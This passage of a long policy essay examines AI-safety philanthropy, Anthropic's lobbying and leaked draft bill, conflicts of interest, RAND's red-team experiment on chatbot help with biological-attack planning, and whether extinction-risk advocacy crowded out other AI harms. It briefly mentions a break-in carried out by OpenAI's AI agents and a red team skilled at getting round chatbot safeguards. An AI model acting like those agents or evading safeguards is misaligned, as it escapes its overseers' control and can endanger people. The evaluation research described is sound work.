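The $5 million cost makes regulation profitable for the large company under the rule without a threshold, as Raji argues, but only an expense under the rule with one, as Levine argues. Other figures would change the size of the effect, and if the small developer could survive the cost, the large company might lose money under both rules.

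Even with a threshold, the problem remains for a company trying to enter the top tier. Suppose a training run above the threshold costs $100 million and compliance costs another $5 million. That extra 5% would deter few investors who could afford the run. But chips and training methods improve, and if the same run later costs $25 million, the same compliance bill adds 20%. More developers could also afford runs above the threshold. Small companies that are exempt today may therefore have to comply in a few years unless the government raises the threshold.

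Licensing can also cause delays, which the table leaves out. A developer needs permission before it can go ahead, so a slow or cautious agency can hold it up for months. A company with an approved model on the market can withstand the wait more easily than a challenger with no product and limited cash. Established companies also have more lawyers and more chances to get to know the regulator. These are good reasons to expect licensing, even with a threshold, to protect the leaders more than a duty to report would.

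Levine's defence depended on details missing from the main proposal of the time. The framework from Senators Blumenthal and Hawley called for licensing sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, and models used in high-risk situations, such as facial recognition. It gave no compute threshold, and plenty of small firms make facial recognition software. Biden's executive order did set thresholds, but it required reports rather than licences. The critics' objection to the Senate framework was therefore reasonable, but it doesn't apply to every rule that Open Philanthropy's grantees supported.

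### What self-interest and sincere belief would predict

A company's support for regulation is weak evidence of its motives. Altman urged Congress to license advanced AI developers, and he could have done so because he feared the technology, wanted protection from competitors, or both. The motives are easier to tell apart when a rule would hurt the company's own business. A company interested only in profit should favour rules that mainly burden its rivals, oppose any power to stop its own releases, and want Congress to override stricter state laws. A company that fears catastrophe should accept some rules that hurt its business and not object to exempting developers whose models are harmless.

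The difference is less clear in practice because a worried company also has to stay in business. Anthropic has long reasoned that being among the leaders in AI gives it influence in Washington, which it can use to argue for safety (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*). Someone who sincerely believes this can persuade themselves to accept almost any commercially convenient compromise.

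In June 2023 the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark tweeted that he opposed licensing because it "looks like picking winners". This counts against the theory that the funders promoted licensing to enrich Anthropic, in which Moskovitz had invested. RAND's Jeff Alstott had sent his licensing proposal to congressional staff two months earlier, and researchers funded by Open Philanthropy kept arguing for licensing after Clark had publicly rejected it. The tweet is weaker evidence that Anthropic was putting safety before profit. The company was two years old, while OpenAI had $13 billion from Microsoft, and Clark may have doubted that Anthropic would be one of the winners.

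### The companies and later bills

California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, was a better test because it contained the kind of threshold Levine had described. It would have required safety plans from developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train, and let the state sue those developers over catastrophic harm. The sister organisation of the Center for AI Safety, an Open Philanthropy grantee, co-sponsored it. OpenAI opposed it and said the federal government should set such rules. Anthropic asked for amendments, including limits on the state's power to act before any harm had occurred, then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the benefits of the amended bill probably outweighed its costs. Newsom vetoed the bill.

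OpenAI's opposition to the bill fits the right-hand column of the table, which describes a large company that cares about its costs. It also put OpenAI at odds with a group in Open Philanthropy's network, which is hard to explain if the network existed to serve OpenAI. Anthropic weakened the bill and then gave it lukewarm support, which either motive could explain.

Anthropic endorsed the state's next attempt, SB 53, in 2025. The law requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and its heaviest duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Anthropic had already published a safety policy, so the law required little change from it while making rivals do something similar. Either concern for safety or commercial interest could explain the endorsement.

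The evidence most damaging to Anthropic's claim to put safety first came on 16 October 2026, when Politico published a confidential draft of a federal bill that the company had been showing to members of Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises its terms. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine companies and their models. The companies could pay them, as long as the fee did not depend on the result. The bill would also override some state AI laws.

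The figures of $1 billion and 50 people resemble those SB 53 uses to help define the dangers a company must plan for. In Anthropic's draft, however, they limited what the government could do. A regulator who thought a model might cause a disaster in a year's time would have had trouble showing that the risk was imminent.

Safety advocates reacted badly. Hashim thought the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. He wrote that it would arguably make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is under existing law, and he saw business interests winning out over safety. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, called the reaction "viscerally angry" and reported that the company would rewrite part of the text.

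Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, gave a more innocent explanation. He said congressional offices had wanted to see the company's published proposals in the form of a bill, and that the draft left out some of what Anthropic hoped would become law. Mowshowitz (2026) answered in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that anyone who circulates a bill is understood to be asking for what is in it. This seems right about how Congress works. If a company known for its worries about AI starts with a modest request, legislators will reasonably conclude that nobody in the industry thinks more is necessary.

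The draft bill is closer to what a self-interested company would want than anything else in Anthropic's record, particularly because it would have overridden state laws and given only a narrow power to block releases. It was not simply a way to avoid regulation, though, because compulsory evaluation would still have cost the company money.

Anthropic has since asked for more regulation. On 30 November Dario Amodei published an essay with five principles for legislation. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports his warning that nobody should trust big technology companies to regulate themselves. A week later he defended the company's record in a long post, which the Chinese news site Phoenix translated (凤凰网科技, *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？*, 2026). He promised to support compulsory testing and audits, outside evaluators with the same kind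 of access as employees, and waiting periods to slow the use of AI to build its successors. He said rules should also be able to delay or prevent the release of a dangerous model, and federal law should mainly set a minimum that states could exceed. Amodei conceded that the leaked draft's clause on state laws had been too broad and that the company should not have presented the text as a seemingly complete bill. He denied having given up on strong rules and said the earlier approach had sought the strictest measures that were politically possible.

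These promises would burden Anthropic more than the October draft, though a cynic could say they also help it, because a waiting period that binds everyone slows the companies trying to catch up as well as the leader. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, writes that Amodei was asking the government to impose his own proposals on all the leading developers, and that the proposals had met with a chilly reception outside Anthropic. His promises will be easier to judge when a bill containing these measures comes to a vote.

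By then Anthropic and many of its early supporters had drifted apart. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes an acrimonious split between the company and the safety movement that had helped to create it. Critics in 2023 often treated Open Philanthropy, its grantees and Anthropic as a single interest. The dispute over the draft bill is strong evidence that they were not a single interest by 2026.

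### What happened to Moskovitz's shares

Moskovitz told Politico in October 2023 that any returns from his investment in Anthropic would be "entirely redirected back into our philanthropic work". He said he had invested for the same reason he made grants, to deal with the safety and security of powerful AI. Outsiders had to rely on his word then, because he still owned the shares and such a public promise is difficult to enforce. Stretton's worry about people who stood to gain was therefore reasonable at the time.

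In early 2025 Moskovitz and Tuna gave up the shares. *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* (Coacci, 2025) reports that they moved a $500 million stake into a nonprofit vehicle that would reinvest the returns. According to the Washington Examiner, they did this to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, when the stake was worth billions. The couple had given up one of the more profitable investments of the decade before they could sell it on the stock market, which is hard to explain if they had funded AI policy to make money.

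Levine would not tell the New York Times which nonprofit holds the shares. A nonprofit can spend its gains on AI policy, and outsiders cannot check whether this one does. The couple could settle the question by naming it, which would do them little harm.

When Anthropic's shares were about to start trading, Moskovitz, who had been a non-voting observer on its board, told the newspaper that "Anthropic and everyone else on the frontier should slow down and stop racing". If investors or regulators took his advice, the stake would probably lose value. A statement is weaker evidence of his motives than a donation, but one would not expect someone trying to raise the share price to give this advice.

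### Conflicts of interest without a profit motive

A conflict of interest exists when someone who is supposed to decide a question on its merits has another reason to prefer one answer. The reason is usually personal gain, but it can also be loyalty to a spouse or the wish to keep access to a company. A person who completely resists the temptation still has the conflict, which is why a judge withdraws from a case involving a relative even if nobody has proved bias.

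The couple gave away their Anthropic shares, so they no longer stood to profit from them personally, but the causes they support still benefit if the share price rises. If a nonprofit's $500 million stake doubles, it has another $500 million for malaria nets or AI research. A donor who cares deeply about those causes may want that money as much as an ordinary investor wants a personal profit. The same donor may also fear what the company is building, and Moskovitz, at least in public, appears to have given that fear more weight than the potential gain.

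Karnofsky directed Open Philanthropy's AI strategy in 2023 while his wife was president of Anthropic. Even if her shares had been worthless, he would have found it hard to judge a proposal to restrict her company as a stranger would. Open Philanthropy's interest in access to AI companies, its reason for joining OpenAI's board, could also distort its judgement. That interest gave it a reason not to fund campaigns that would anger those companies, even when the campaigners might be right. Nothing in the public record establishes that it turned anyone down for this reason.

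The problem has grown since 2023 because Anthropic's wealth is about to become a major source of charitable money. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that the company's seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offering price. Many employees also plan to donate, although most cannot sell or give away the bulk of their shares until spring 2027. *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) names Open Philanthropy's successor as one of the two main vehicles expected to handle the new money from AI companies.

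Coefficient Giving also funds people who examine those companies. In November 2025 it gave $36 million to Redwood Research, a safety organisation that OpenAI brought in to analyse a break-in by its AI agents the following July. The Next Web argues that independent scrutiny of advanced AI is coming to depend on the valuations of the companies being examined. By a rough calculation, a 10% fall in Anthropic's shares would shrink the founders' pledge by about $11 billion, more than five times what Coefficient expected to give away in 2026. Evaluators could therefore have a stake in Anthropic's valuation without profiting personally, because an alarming report that caused such a fall would reduce the money available to their field.

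Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, told Smith that it is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation" and that the prospective donors are a collection of individuals. A few thousand people are less likely than one to withdraw their support together over an unwelcome report. But if most of their wealth is in the same company's shares, a change in the share price would affect them all at once. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that the likely recipients are very aware of FTX, whose collapse in 2022 wiped out money that many effective-altruist groups had been counting on. Donors could reduce the risk by selling their shares early and spreading the proceeds, or by paying evaluators from a fund set aside years in advance, so that no single report could affect its writers' budget.

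## Was the research behind the warnings sound?

Members of Congress were questioning the quality of AI safety research well before Anthropic's wealth complicated the field's funding. On 14 December 2023, six members of the House Science Committee, three from each party, wrote to NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, about the outside research that the agency's new AI Safety Institute was preparing to fund. The signatories were Frank Lucas, Zoe Lofgren and the senior members of two subcommittees. One of them, Jay Obernolte, later became a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, so at least one signatory was willing to regulate advanced AI.

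### The committee's complaints

The members' first complaint was about process. In *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*, Lucas's spokesperson, Heather Vaughan, said that NIST staff told committee aides on 2 November, three days after Biden signed the executive order, that the agency intended to give AI safety grants to two outside groups. By her account, NIST had posted no notice and held no visible competition. It also did not mention the plan at a public listening session on 17 November or at a briefing for congressional staff on 11 December.

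The members did not name either group in their letter. Two anonymous sources told Politico that one of the groups was RAND, and Vaughan would not confirm or deny it. One source was an AI researcher and the other worked on policy for a major technology company, which might have its own preferences about who designs tests for AI products. Nobody publicly identified the second group.

NIST replied that it was "exploring options for a competitive process" and that "no determinations have been made". It would not say whether its staff had mentioned RAND on 2 November. If Vaughan's account is right, the agency had either changed its mind by mid-December or begun to describe its plans more tentatively. Politico's wording also became more tentative, from a "planned" research partnership in the mid-December story to RAND being "in the running" in *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, a version of Bordelon's 30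 December article.

This complaint was sound whether or not RAND deserved the money. A competition lets other groups apply and requires the agency to compare them, which is especially useful in a small field where many candidates share a donor. NIST had a reason to hurry, because the order had given it a lot of work with short deadlines. But that doesn't explain why it didn't mention the plan in two meetings about the institute.

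The second complaint was about the research itself. *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (2023), published by Rep. Valerie Foushee's office, quotes the members as saying that the field's findings were "often self-referential" and had not benefited from criticism by subject experts. They also said that researchers disagreed about the field's scope and definitions. They expected good tests of AI systems to take years to develop, and they wanted NIST to hold grant recipients to the standards of other federally funded science. Nextgov reports that they also worried about invalid evaluation methods and about companies keeping research secret.

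Disagreement over definitions is normal in a young field and doesn't make its findings wrong. Self-reference is more serious, because when researchers cite one another, one guess can look like several independent results. The members had identified a real danger, but a few examples in a letter could not show how common it was.

### What became of the RAND grant

It is unclear whether NIST ever made the award. In March 2024 VentureBeat's *NIST staffers revolt against potential appointment of effective altruist AI researcher* still called it a "potential grant". RAND does not appear in NIST's *Measurement Science and Engineering (MSE) Research Grant Programs FY24 Financial Assistance Awards*, but this is weak evidence that it received no award, because the list also omits $6 million that NIST awarded to Carnegie Mellon University through the same programme in September 2024, for a centre to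 study how to test AI systems.

The plan could have failed for reasons unrelated to the letter. Congress had cut NIST's programmes by about 10% for 2024. NIST (2024) told the same House committee that it had limited university grants and made other savings to keep its database of software vulnerabilities running. FedScoop reports that the Trump administration later renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

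### Had anyone reviewed RAND's report?

In a footnote, the committee members cited a recent RAND report on AI and biological attacks as a worrying example of research that had not gone through academic peer review. They almost certainly meant an interim report that RAND published in October 2023. RAND spokeswoman Erin Dick replied that the committee had misrepresented the work. According to an updated version of Politico's story, reposted as *Congress Warns Science Agency Over AI Grant To Techlinked Think Tank* (2023), she said the report had passed RAND's usual quality checks, including peer review.

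Both sides could be right, because they meant different things by peer review. At an academic journal, an editor from outside the authors' organisation chooses the reviewers and can refuse to publish. RAND arranges its own reviews and publishes its own reports. In the final version of the study, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024), Mouton, Lucas and Guest thank three peer reviewers and a fourth expert who gave detailed comments. One of the four was a RAND employee and two were adjunct researchers there. The other, James Michael Gilmore, had run operational testing at the Defense Department.

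The reviewers were qualified, and RAND named them, which many journals do not do. But three of the four had ties to the publisher, so the committee had a point about independence. The reviewers also missed an arithmetical error. The paper reports that 36 of the 209,706 terrorist attacks in a database covering 50 years involved a biological weapon, and it gives this as 0.0001% when the correct figure is about 0.02%. The error doesn't affect the paper's conclusions, but an extra reader might have caught it.

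### From alarming answers to a controlled comparison

The interim report, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2023), described RAND's method and gave some early results. It found that chatbots could produce concerning text but left the text's practical effect to future research. In its 17 October newsletter, *Could AI Be Misused to Plan Biological Attacks?* (2023), RAND gave two examples of requests for such text and acknowledged that the chatbots might add nothing to the harmful information already online.

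That question mattered because a frightening reply from a chatbot is weak evidence of danger if an ordinary search would have produced the same material. RAND published the examples before it had an answer. Deborah Raji, the Berkeley researcher who had criticised licensing, made this objection in Bordelon's 30 December article. She was responding to a study that Bordelon did not name, by researchers with Open Philanthropy funding. "There's nothing exceptional about the fact that it's coming from an LLM versus Google," she said. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of system behind ChatGPT.) If she meant RAND's interim report, RAND had already conceded that it did not know the answer.

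*Propaganda or Science*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argued that researchers should also show that lack of information is what stops people from making biological weapons. Even if a chatbot supplies information that is hard to find elsewhere, the main obstacle might be practical skill or equipment.

RAND's experiment tested the first of these objections. The researchers formed 12 teams of three people, who played attackers in four invented scenarios. For each scenario, one team had only the internet, and the other two each had a different chatbot as well. The researchers assigned the teams at random. Each team had seven weeks and up to 80 hours per member to write a plan, and nobody did any laboratory work.

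Four experts scored each plan's biological feasibility from 1 to 9, and four others scored its operational feasibility on the same scale. They discussed their disagreements before giving final scores. RAND then took the geometric mean of the two scores, which is the square root of their product, and called it viability. This measure penalises plans whose two scores are far apart. A plan with scores of 3 and 3 gets a 3, whereas one with 5 and 1 gets 2.2, although both have an ordinary average of 3.

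| Access | Teams | Average viability | Difference from internet only | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 4 | 3.52 | | |
| Internet and chatbot A | 4 | 3.64 | +0.12 | 0.87 |
| Internet and chatbot B | 4 | 2.96 | −0.56 | 0.25 |
| Internet and either chatbot | 8 | 3.30 | −0.22 | 0.64 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the chatbots had no effect. Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant only if the p-value is below 0.05, and none of these is close. No plan reached the range that RAND called satisfactory. Mouton and his colleagues concluded that planning such an attack was beyond the capabilities of the language models available in summer 2023. In a note, they compared one team's remarks with Raji's objection and quoted her.

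### How much the null result showed

The experiment was too small to rule out a useful effect. The 95% confidence interval for the chatbots' average effect, calculated from RAND's published figures, runs from 1.2 points worse to 0.8 points better. This is roughly the range of true effects compatible with the data. An improvement of 0.8 would be considerable, since the average score without a chatbot was 3.5. RAND estimated that detecting a difference of 0.22 would take ten times as many teams, but the usual formula gives about 16 times as many, or nearly 200 teams.

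Differences between the teams made the effect of the chatbots harder to see. RAND added three teams during the study, including one whose members were skilled at getting round chatbots' safeguards. That team scored 5.24, the highest of all 15, but RAND attributed this mainly to careful reading of published research, with little help from the chatbot. The team had also started late and missed the experts' discussion, which had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. Subtracting half a point would put its score below the 5.11 of the best original team, but still well above those of the other teams working on the same scenario.

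Walsh (2024), writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, thought RAND had overstated its result when it announced that language models did not increase the risk of a biological attack. The study had measured only planning. RAND had also withheld the names of the two chatbots, which made it harder to repeat the test or compare them with later models. The researchers said they did not want isolated examples to mislead readers about particular products. Withholding details is understandable when they could be dangerous, but a model's name seldom is, and the committee had complained about such secrecy.

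The report was more careful than the announcement, stating that its results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk". The study did not test models without safeguards, and chatbot A refused many detailed questions, so part of the null result may reflect those refusals. Anyone who cited the study as proof that AI could not help with such weapons overstated its findings.

The finding is still useful evidence about RAND. Jeff Alstott oversaw the group of projects that included the study, and its authors thanked Matheny for stressing the subject's importance. Although both men had warned Congress and RAND had received money from Open Philanthropy, it published a result that helped the sceptics. *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs* publicised the result on the Effective Altruism Forum. Its writer thought they had shared earlier claims about the danger and wanted the negative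 result to be known as well.

RAND's funding disclosure was less satisfactory. The report attributes the money to "gifts from RAND supporters and income from operations" without naming a donor, so readers could not tell from the disclosure whether Open Philanthropy had paid for the study.

### The argument about measurement

One of Politico's anonymous sources complained that people who worked on existential risk had "no benchmarks that they're using". This was already out of date for the RAND project in December 2023. The project's teams had used the chatbots in August and September, months before the committee wrote its letter, in a study with a control group and a scoring scale. The researchers later cited the committee's call for better metrics as one of their aims. The complaint is a fairer criticism of predictions about human extinction, which nobody can test by experiment.

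Rumman Chowdhury, who had testified to the committee in June about red-teaming, welcomed the letter for a different reason. She told Politico that people were presenting ideological positions in scientific language to decide what counted as AI governance. Even a well-designed experiment does not resolve this objection, because someone still has to choose which harm to measure. For example, NIST would learn nothing about bias in hiring software from a good test of whether AI helps people make biological weapons.

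Some NIST employees had similar worries. According to VentureBeat's anonymous sources, staff threatened in March 2024 to resign over the expected appointment of Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who had advised Open Philanthropy, to a senior post at the AI Safety Institute. They feared that his links with effective altruism would compromise the agency's objectivity. Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy group, called Christiano "extremely qualified" for the institute's work on weapons but sympathised with the staff. He said NIST was used to well-grounded measurement and was now trying to evaluate "hypothetical risks".

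NIST could not avoid this problem by hiring other people. If it waited for a disaster, it would get excellent data, but too late to prevent that disaster. Alexander Berger of Open Philanthropy made a version of this argument to Politico, saying that data on catastrophes are limited because the catastrophes have not happened yet. This justifies studying a danger before it has victims, but it doesn't justify treating every imagined danger as likely. Experiments such as RAND's offer a middle course because they measure one step towards the harm without causing it.

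Choosing who pays for these studies is also awkward. Walsh pointed out that readers will suspect a conflict of interest when AI companies fund studies of their own models, while a nonprofit such as RAND may have no access to unreleased models. The companies' main critics in Washington wanted researchers to be independent of both the companies and Open Philanthropy. In 2023 that would have left the government to pay for much of the work, which is one reason the committee's demand for an open competition mattered.

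### Evidence from later models

The 2023 results quickly became dated. In early 2024 OpenAI published an experiment in which people worked alone on a single scenario, with or without GPT-4. It found "at most a mild uplift" in their accuracy, which was not statistically significant. Critics objected that the difference would have been significant without a statistical correction OpenAI had applied. Walsh had reservations about this study too, because it also tested access to information and not the ability to make anything.

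That summer, government scientists at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a federal research centre, began testing how well GPT-4o could help people with standard tasks in biological research (Pannu, Gebauer and colleagues, 2024, *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks*). These tests were closer to laboratory practice, which RAND had left out.

The companies' own assessments changed in 2025. In May Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards, saying it could no longer rule out that the model would give significant help to someone with basic technical training who wanted to make such a weapon. In July OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT agent, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm. Neither company had shown that a novice would succeed. A company may gain some prestige by describing its product as dangerously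 capable, but extra safeguards cost money and annoy customers.

RAND researchers Brent and McKelvey (2025) went further in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, concluding that existing models could already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons. This does not contradict RAND's earlier study, in which Mouton and his colleagues used models from summer 2023 and warned that their findings might not last. However, Brent and McKelvey argued from examples of what models could do, whereas Mouton and his colleagues had designed their experiment to avoid that kind of argument. The later paper is good evidence that the models had become more capable, but weaker evidence of how much they would improve a real attacker's chances.

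Raji's objection was therefore reasonable in December 2023, and RAND's experiment supported it a few weeks later. By the end of 2025, the claim that a chatbot offered nothing beyond a search engine was much harder to defend. Two anonymous biosecurity researchers had gone further, telling Politico that they saw little to no evidence that current or future models would significantly raise the risk. Their claim about future models has held up worst, since no test of a 2023 chatbot could have supported it.

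The committee's complaint about measurement has held up better. In *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested software for marking models' answers to biology questions, but said they needed a more rigorous study before drawing firm conclusions about its accuracy. Brent and McKelvey also asked for better benchmarks. In June 2025, experts from universities, industry and government met and were still discussing obstacles to understanding and identifying threats that combine AI and biology, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026). The federation organised the meeting with the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI's extreme risks, so sceptics were not the only people acknowledging these obstacles.

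One researcher complained to Politico in 2023 that Washington "skipped entirely over the body of risk research that asks, 'Is there risk?'" By August 2026, RAND had moved on from that question to how governments, scientists and companies should respond. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) reports that a new RAND study proposed nine ways to reduce a danger it considered potentially catastrophic but manageable.

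## Did extreme risks crowd out other AI harms?

Even if the research on catastrophic risk was sound, promoting it could have done harm by leaving Congress no time for the damage AI was already causing. Critics quoted in Politico made this charge repeatedly. In *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, Deborah Raji said lawmakers might neglect bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy, and predicted policies that would be "fundamentally inappropriate". Bordelon's December article added the displacement of workers to the list.

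### The argument from scarce attention

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, said Congress had a very limited attention span for technology and might deal with AI only once. "And if you only have one shot, what do you do?" he asked. On this view, time spent on human extinction leaves Congress less time for harms such as biased hiring software.

Some members of Congress had similar worries. *DC vs. Silicon Valley* quotes Valerie Foushee, the senior Democrat on a House Science subcommittee, who told an October 2023 hearing that existential risks were "distractions pulled from the world of science fiction". Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, thought the people who warned him about such risks were sincere, but said very few of them asked him to "regulate facial recognition technology because there's a bias there". He was talking about groups with technology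 money, so others may have raised bias with him.

RAND's spokesperson, Jeffrey Hiday, replied that analysts could and should discuss catastrophic risks at the same time as AI's other effects. Alexander Berger of Open Philanthropy said it was a mistake to read his foundation's interest in catastrophes as "a dismissal of all other research". These are good answers about research, since different people at RAND can study different things. But Venkatasubramanian was talking about Congress, where one bill often has to wait for another.

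The charge is right only if the donors raised the share of attention that went to catastrophes, total attention was more or less fixed, and the neglected bills would otherwise have had a real chance of passing. The last condition is the most doubtful. A comprehensive privacy bill had already failed in the previous Congress, which ended about five weeks after the release of ChatGPT.

The nearest thing to an eyewitness account of crowding out comes from Nancy Connell, a biosecurity researcher at Rutgers University. She told Bordelon about her time at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which had received extensive funding from Open Philanthropy. She said her superiors repeatedly pressed researchers to focus on global catastrophic biological risks, even at the expense of other topics, and explicitly to win more of the foundation's grants. The centre replied that its work on large-scale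 biological threats began long before the first grant in 2016. That doesn't fully answer her, because a centre that has always studied large threats can still drop smaller subjects. But this is one person's account, and it is about biosecurity research.

### The rest of the executive order

The donors' priorities do not seem to have filled the government's agenda, judging by the executive order of October 2023. Section 4 of the order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Executive Office of the President, 2023), covers the safety and security measures RAND had advised on, but five other sections deal largely with immediate harms.

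| Section | Subject | Examples of its instructions to agencies |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Workers | Study AI's effects on the labour market, write principles for employers, and make clear that staff monitored by AI must be paid for all their hours |
| 7 | Civil rights | Report on AI in sentencing, bail and policing, and issue guidance on hiring by federal contractors and on the screening of tenants |
| 8 | Consumers, patients and students | Create a common way to record clinical errors caused by AI, and write guidance for schools |
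| 9 | Privacy | Identify the personal data that agencies buy from brokers, and fund research on privacy technology |
| 10 | The government's own use of AI | Appoint a chief AI officer in each agency, and set minimum safeguards for uses that affect rights or safety |

Sections 6 to 9 were weaker than section 4 in that they mostly called for reports and guidance, and only "encouraged" independent regulators such as the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau to act. Section 4 required companies to hand over information, but the order placed no new duty on landlords who used biased tenant-screening software. This was probably in part because Biden could use the Defense Production Act to demand reports from AI developers, but could not write new housing law without Congress.

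Section 10 had more force. In March 2024 the White House Office of Management and Budget carried it out with a memo that bound most federal agencies, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*. The memo defined "rights-impacting" AI as any system whose output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on someone's civil rights, equal opportunities or access to essential services. Agencies had until 1 December 2024 to apply minimum practices to such systems or stop using them.

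Under the memo, for example, a benefits agency that used software to flag suspicious claims had to assess the software's risks, test it in realistic conditions, check whether it made more mistakes about some demographic groups than others, and consult the communities affected. If the software led the agency to deny someone's claim, the agency had to tell that person and, where practicable, have a human reconsider the case. For many other uses, people could also opt out and have a human decide, but the memo exempted fraud detection.

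This was stricter than section 4, which gave the government no power to stop a release, but it applied only to the government. The rules also exempted the intelligence agencies and let an agency's chief AI officer waive a requirement that would seriously impede critical operations. A lawyer at the ACLU, the civil liberties group, called the memo "an important step, but only a step", because national security agencies and state governments could still use discriminatory systems largely unchecked. President Trump revoked the order seven weeks after the deadline.

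The White House therefore gave a great deal of attention to the subjects the critics raised in 2023 and 2024. Vice President Kamala Harris also criticised the existential-risk approach in a speech at Britain's AI safety summit, two days after Biden signed the order. Crowding out is hard to see in the executive branch, but agencies can work on many subjects at once, so Congress is the better place to look for it.

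### The Senate's forums and roadmap

Senator Schumer and three colleagues held nine AI Insight Forums between September and December 2023, with 165 guests in total, according to Fortune (2023). Five were mainly about subjects the critics cared about: the workforce; high-impact uses such as lending and health care; elections; privacy and liability; and transparency and copyright. One dealt with what the organisers called "doomsday scenarios". The other three were a general opening session and meetings on innovation and national security.

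Even the doomsday session had a mixed guest list. Axios (2023) listed Malo Bourgon, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, but also Amanda Ballantyne of the AFL-CIO, the trade union federation, and Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests heavily in AI. Raji attended the first forum and Venkatasubramanian the second, so senators heard the crowding-out argument from the people who made it. About half of the 31 people listed for the first forum ran, worked for or had once run a technology company.

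In May 2024 the four senators, as the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, published a roadmap for legislation. Its most concrete request was for at least $32 billion a year in federal spending on non-defence AI innovation. Innovation took up more than four of the roadmap's 20 main pages, while the section on safeguarding against AI risks took up less than two.

The roadmap was vague about catastrophic risk and did not mention licensing. It asked committees to work out when the government should require tests before a model's release, and to estimate how likely artificial general intelligence was and how dangerous it would be. The term usually means AI that matches people on most intellectual tasks, though the senators noted that it had no agreed definition.

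It was firmer on privacy, supporting "a strong comprehensive federal data privacy law". On bias, it only acknowledged that "some have concerns" and encouraged committees to explore how AI might affect groups differently. On copyright, it suggested that committees consider whether developers should disclose their training data. Supporters of licensing and campaigners against biased software had reason to be disappointed, but those seeking federal money for AI research had done well.

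There is some evidence that AI displaced other subjects in Congress in 2023. Tech Policy Press reported that bills on privacy, competition and social media struggled to get attention because lawmakers "started from scratch" on AI. Advocates of those bills had argued that they would let regulators address some of generative AI's risks, but Schumer thought the technology needed a new process. This is close to what Venkatasubramanian feared, but the cause was the novelty of AI as a whole, which could have led a senator to the same choice without any influence from effective altruism.

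### What Congress passed

The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA* covers 147 AI-related laws and provisions that Congress enacted between January 2020 and March 2025. Of these, 111 come from the annual laws that authorise defence spending, and the most common subject is military and public-safety use. The Observatory belongs to CSET, an Open Philanthropy grantee, but readers can check its work against the published texts.

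Most of them commission studies, support research or bring people together, according to the second part of the Emerging Technology Observatory's analysis. Very few place requirements on AI systems. They mention security risks most often, usually meaning attacks on computers and military systems. This focus on security comes more from the defence committees than from either side of the argument about extinction.

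By March 2025 Congress had passed neither the licensing scheme that Senators Blumenthal and Hawley had proposed nor the privacy law that the roadmap supported. The TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025 addresses an immediate harm by making it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. It also requires online platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request.

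The states were more active, and in the summer of 2025 Congress considered a moratorium on state AI rules. Jackson (2025), in *Developing or Using Artificial Intelligence*, notes that 99 senators voted against it. The vote protected state laws on both discrimination and catastrophic risk, so the two camps had the same interest on this question.

### Do warnings about extinction distract the public?

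In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether reading about existential risks makes people less concerned about AI's immediate harms. They ran three online experiments in the first half of 2024 with 9,300 American and 1,500 British participants. Three groups each read five headlines with their opening lines, one group about existential risks, another about immediate harms such as bias, and the third about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep differences in tone from affecting the answers.

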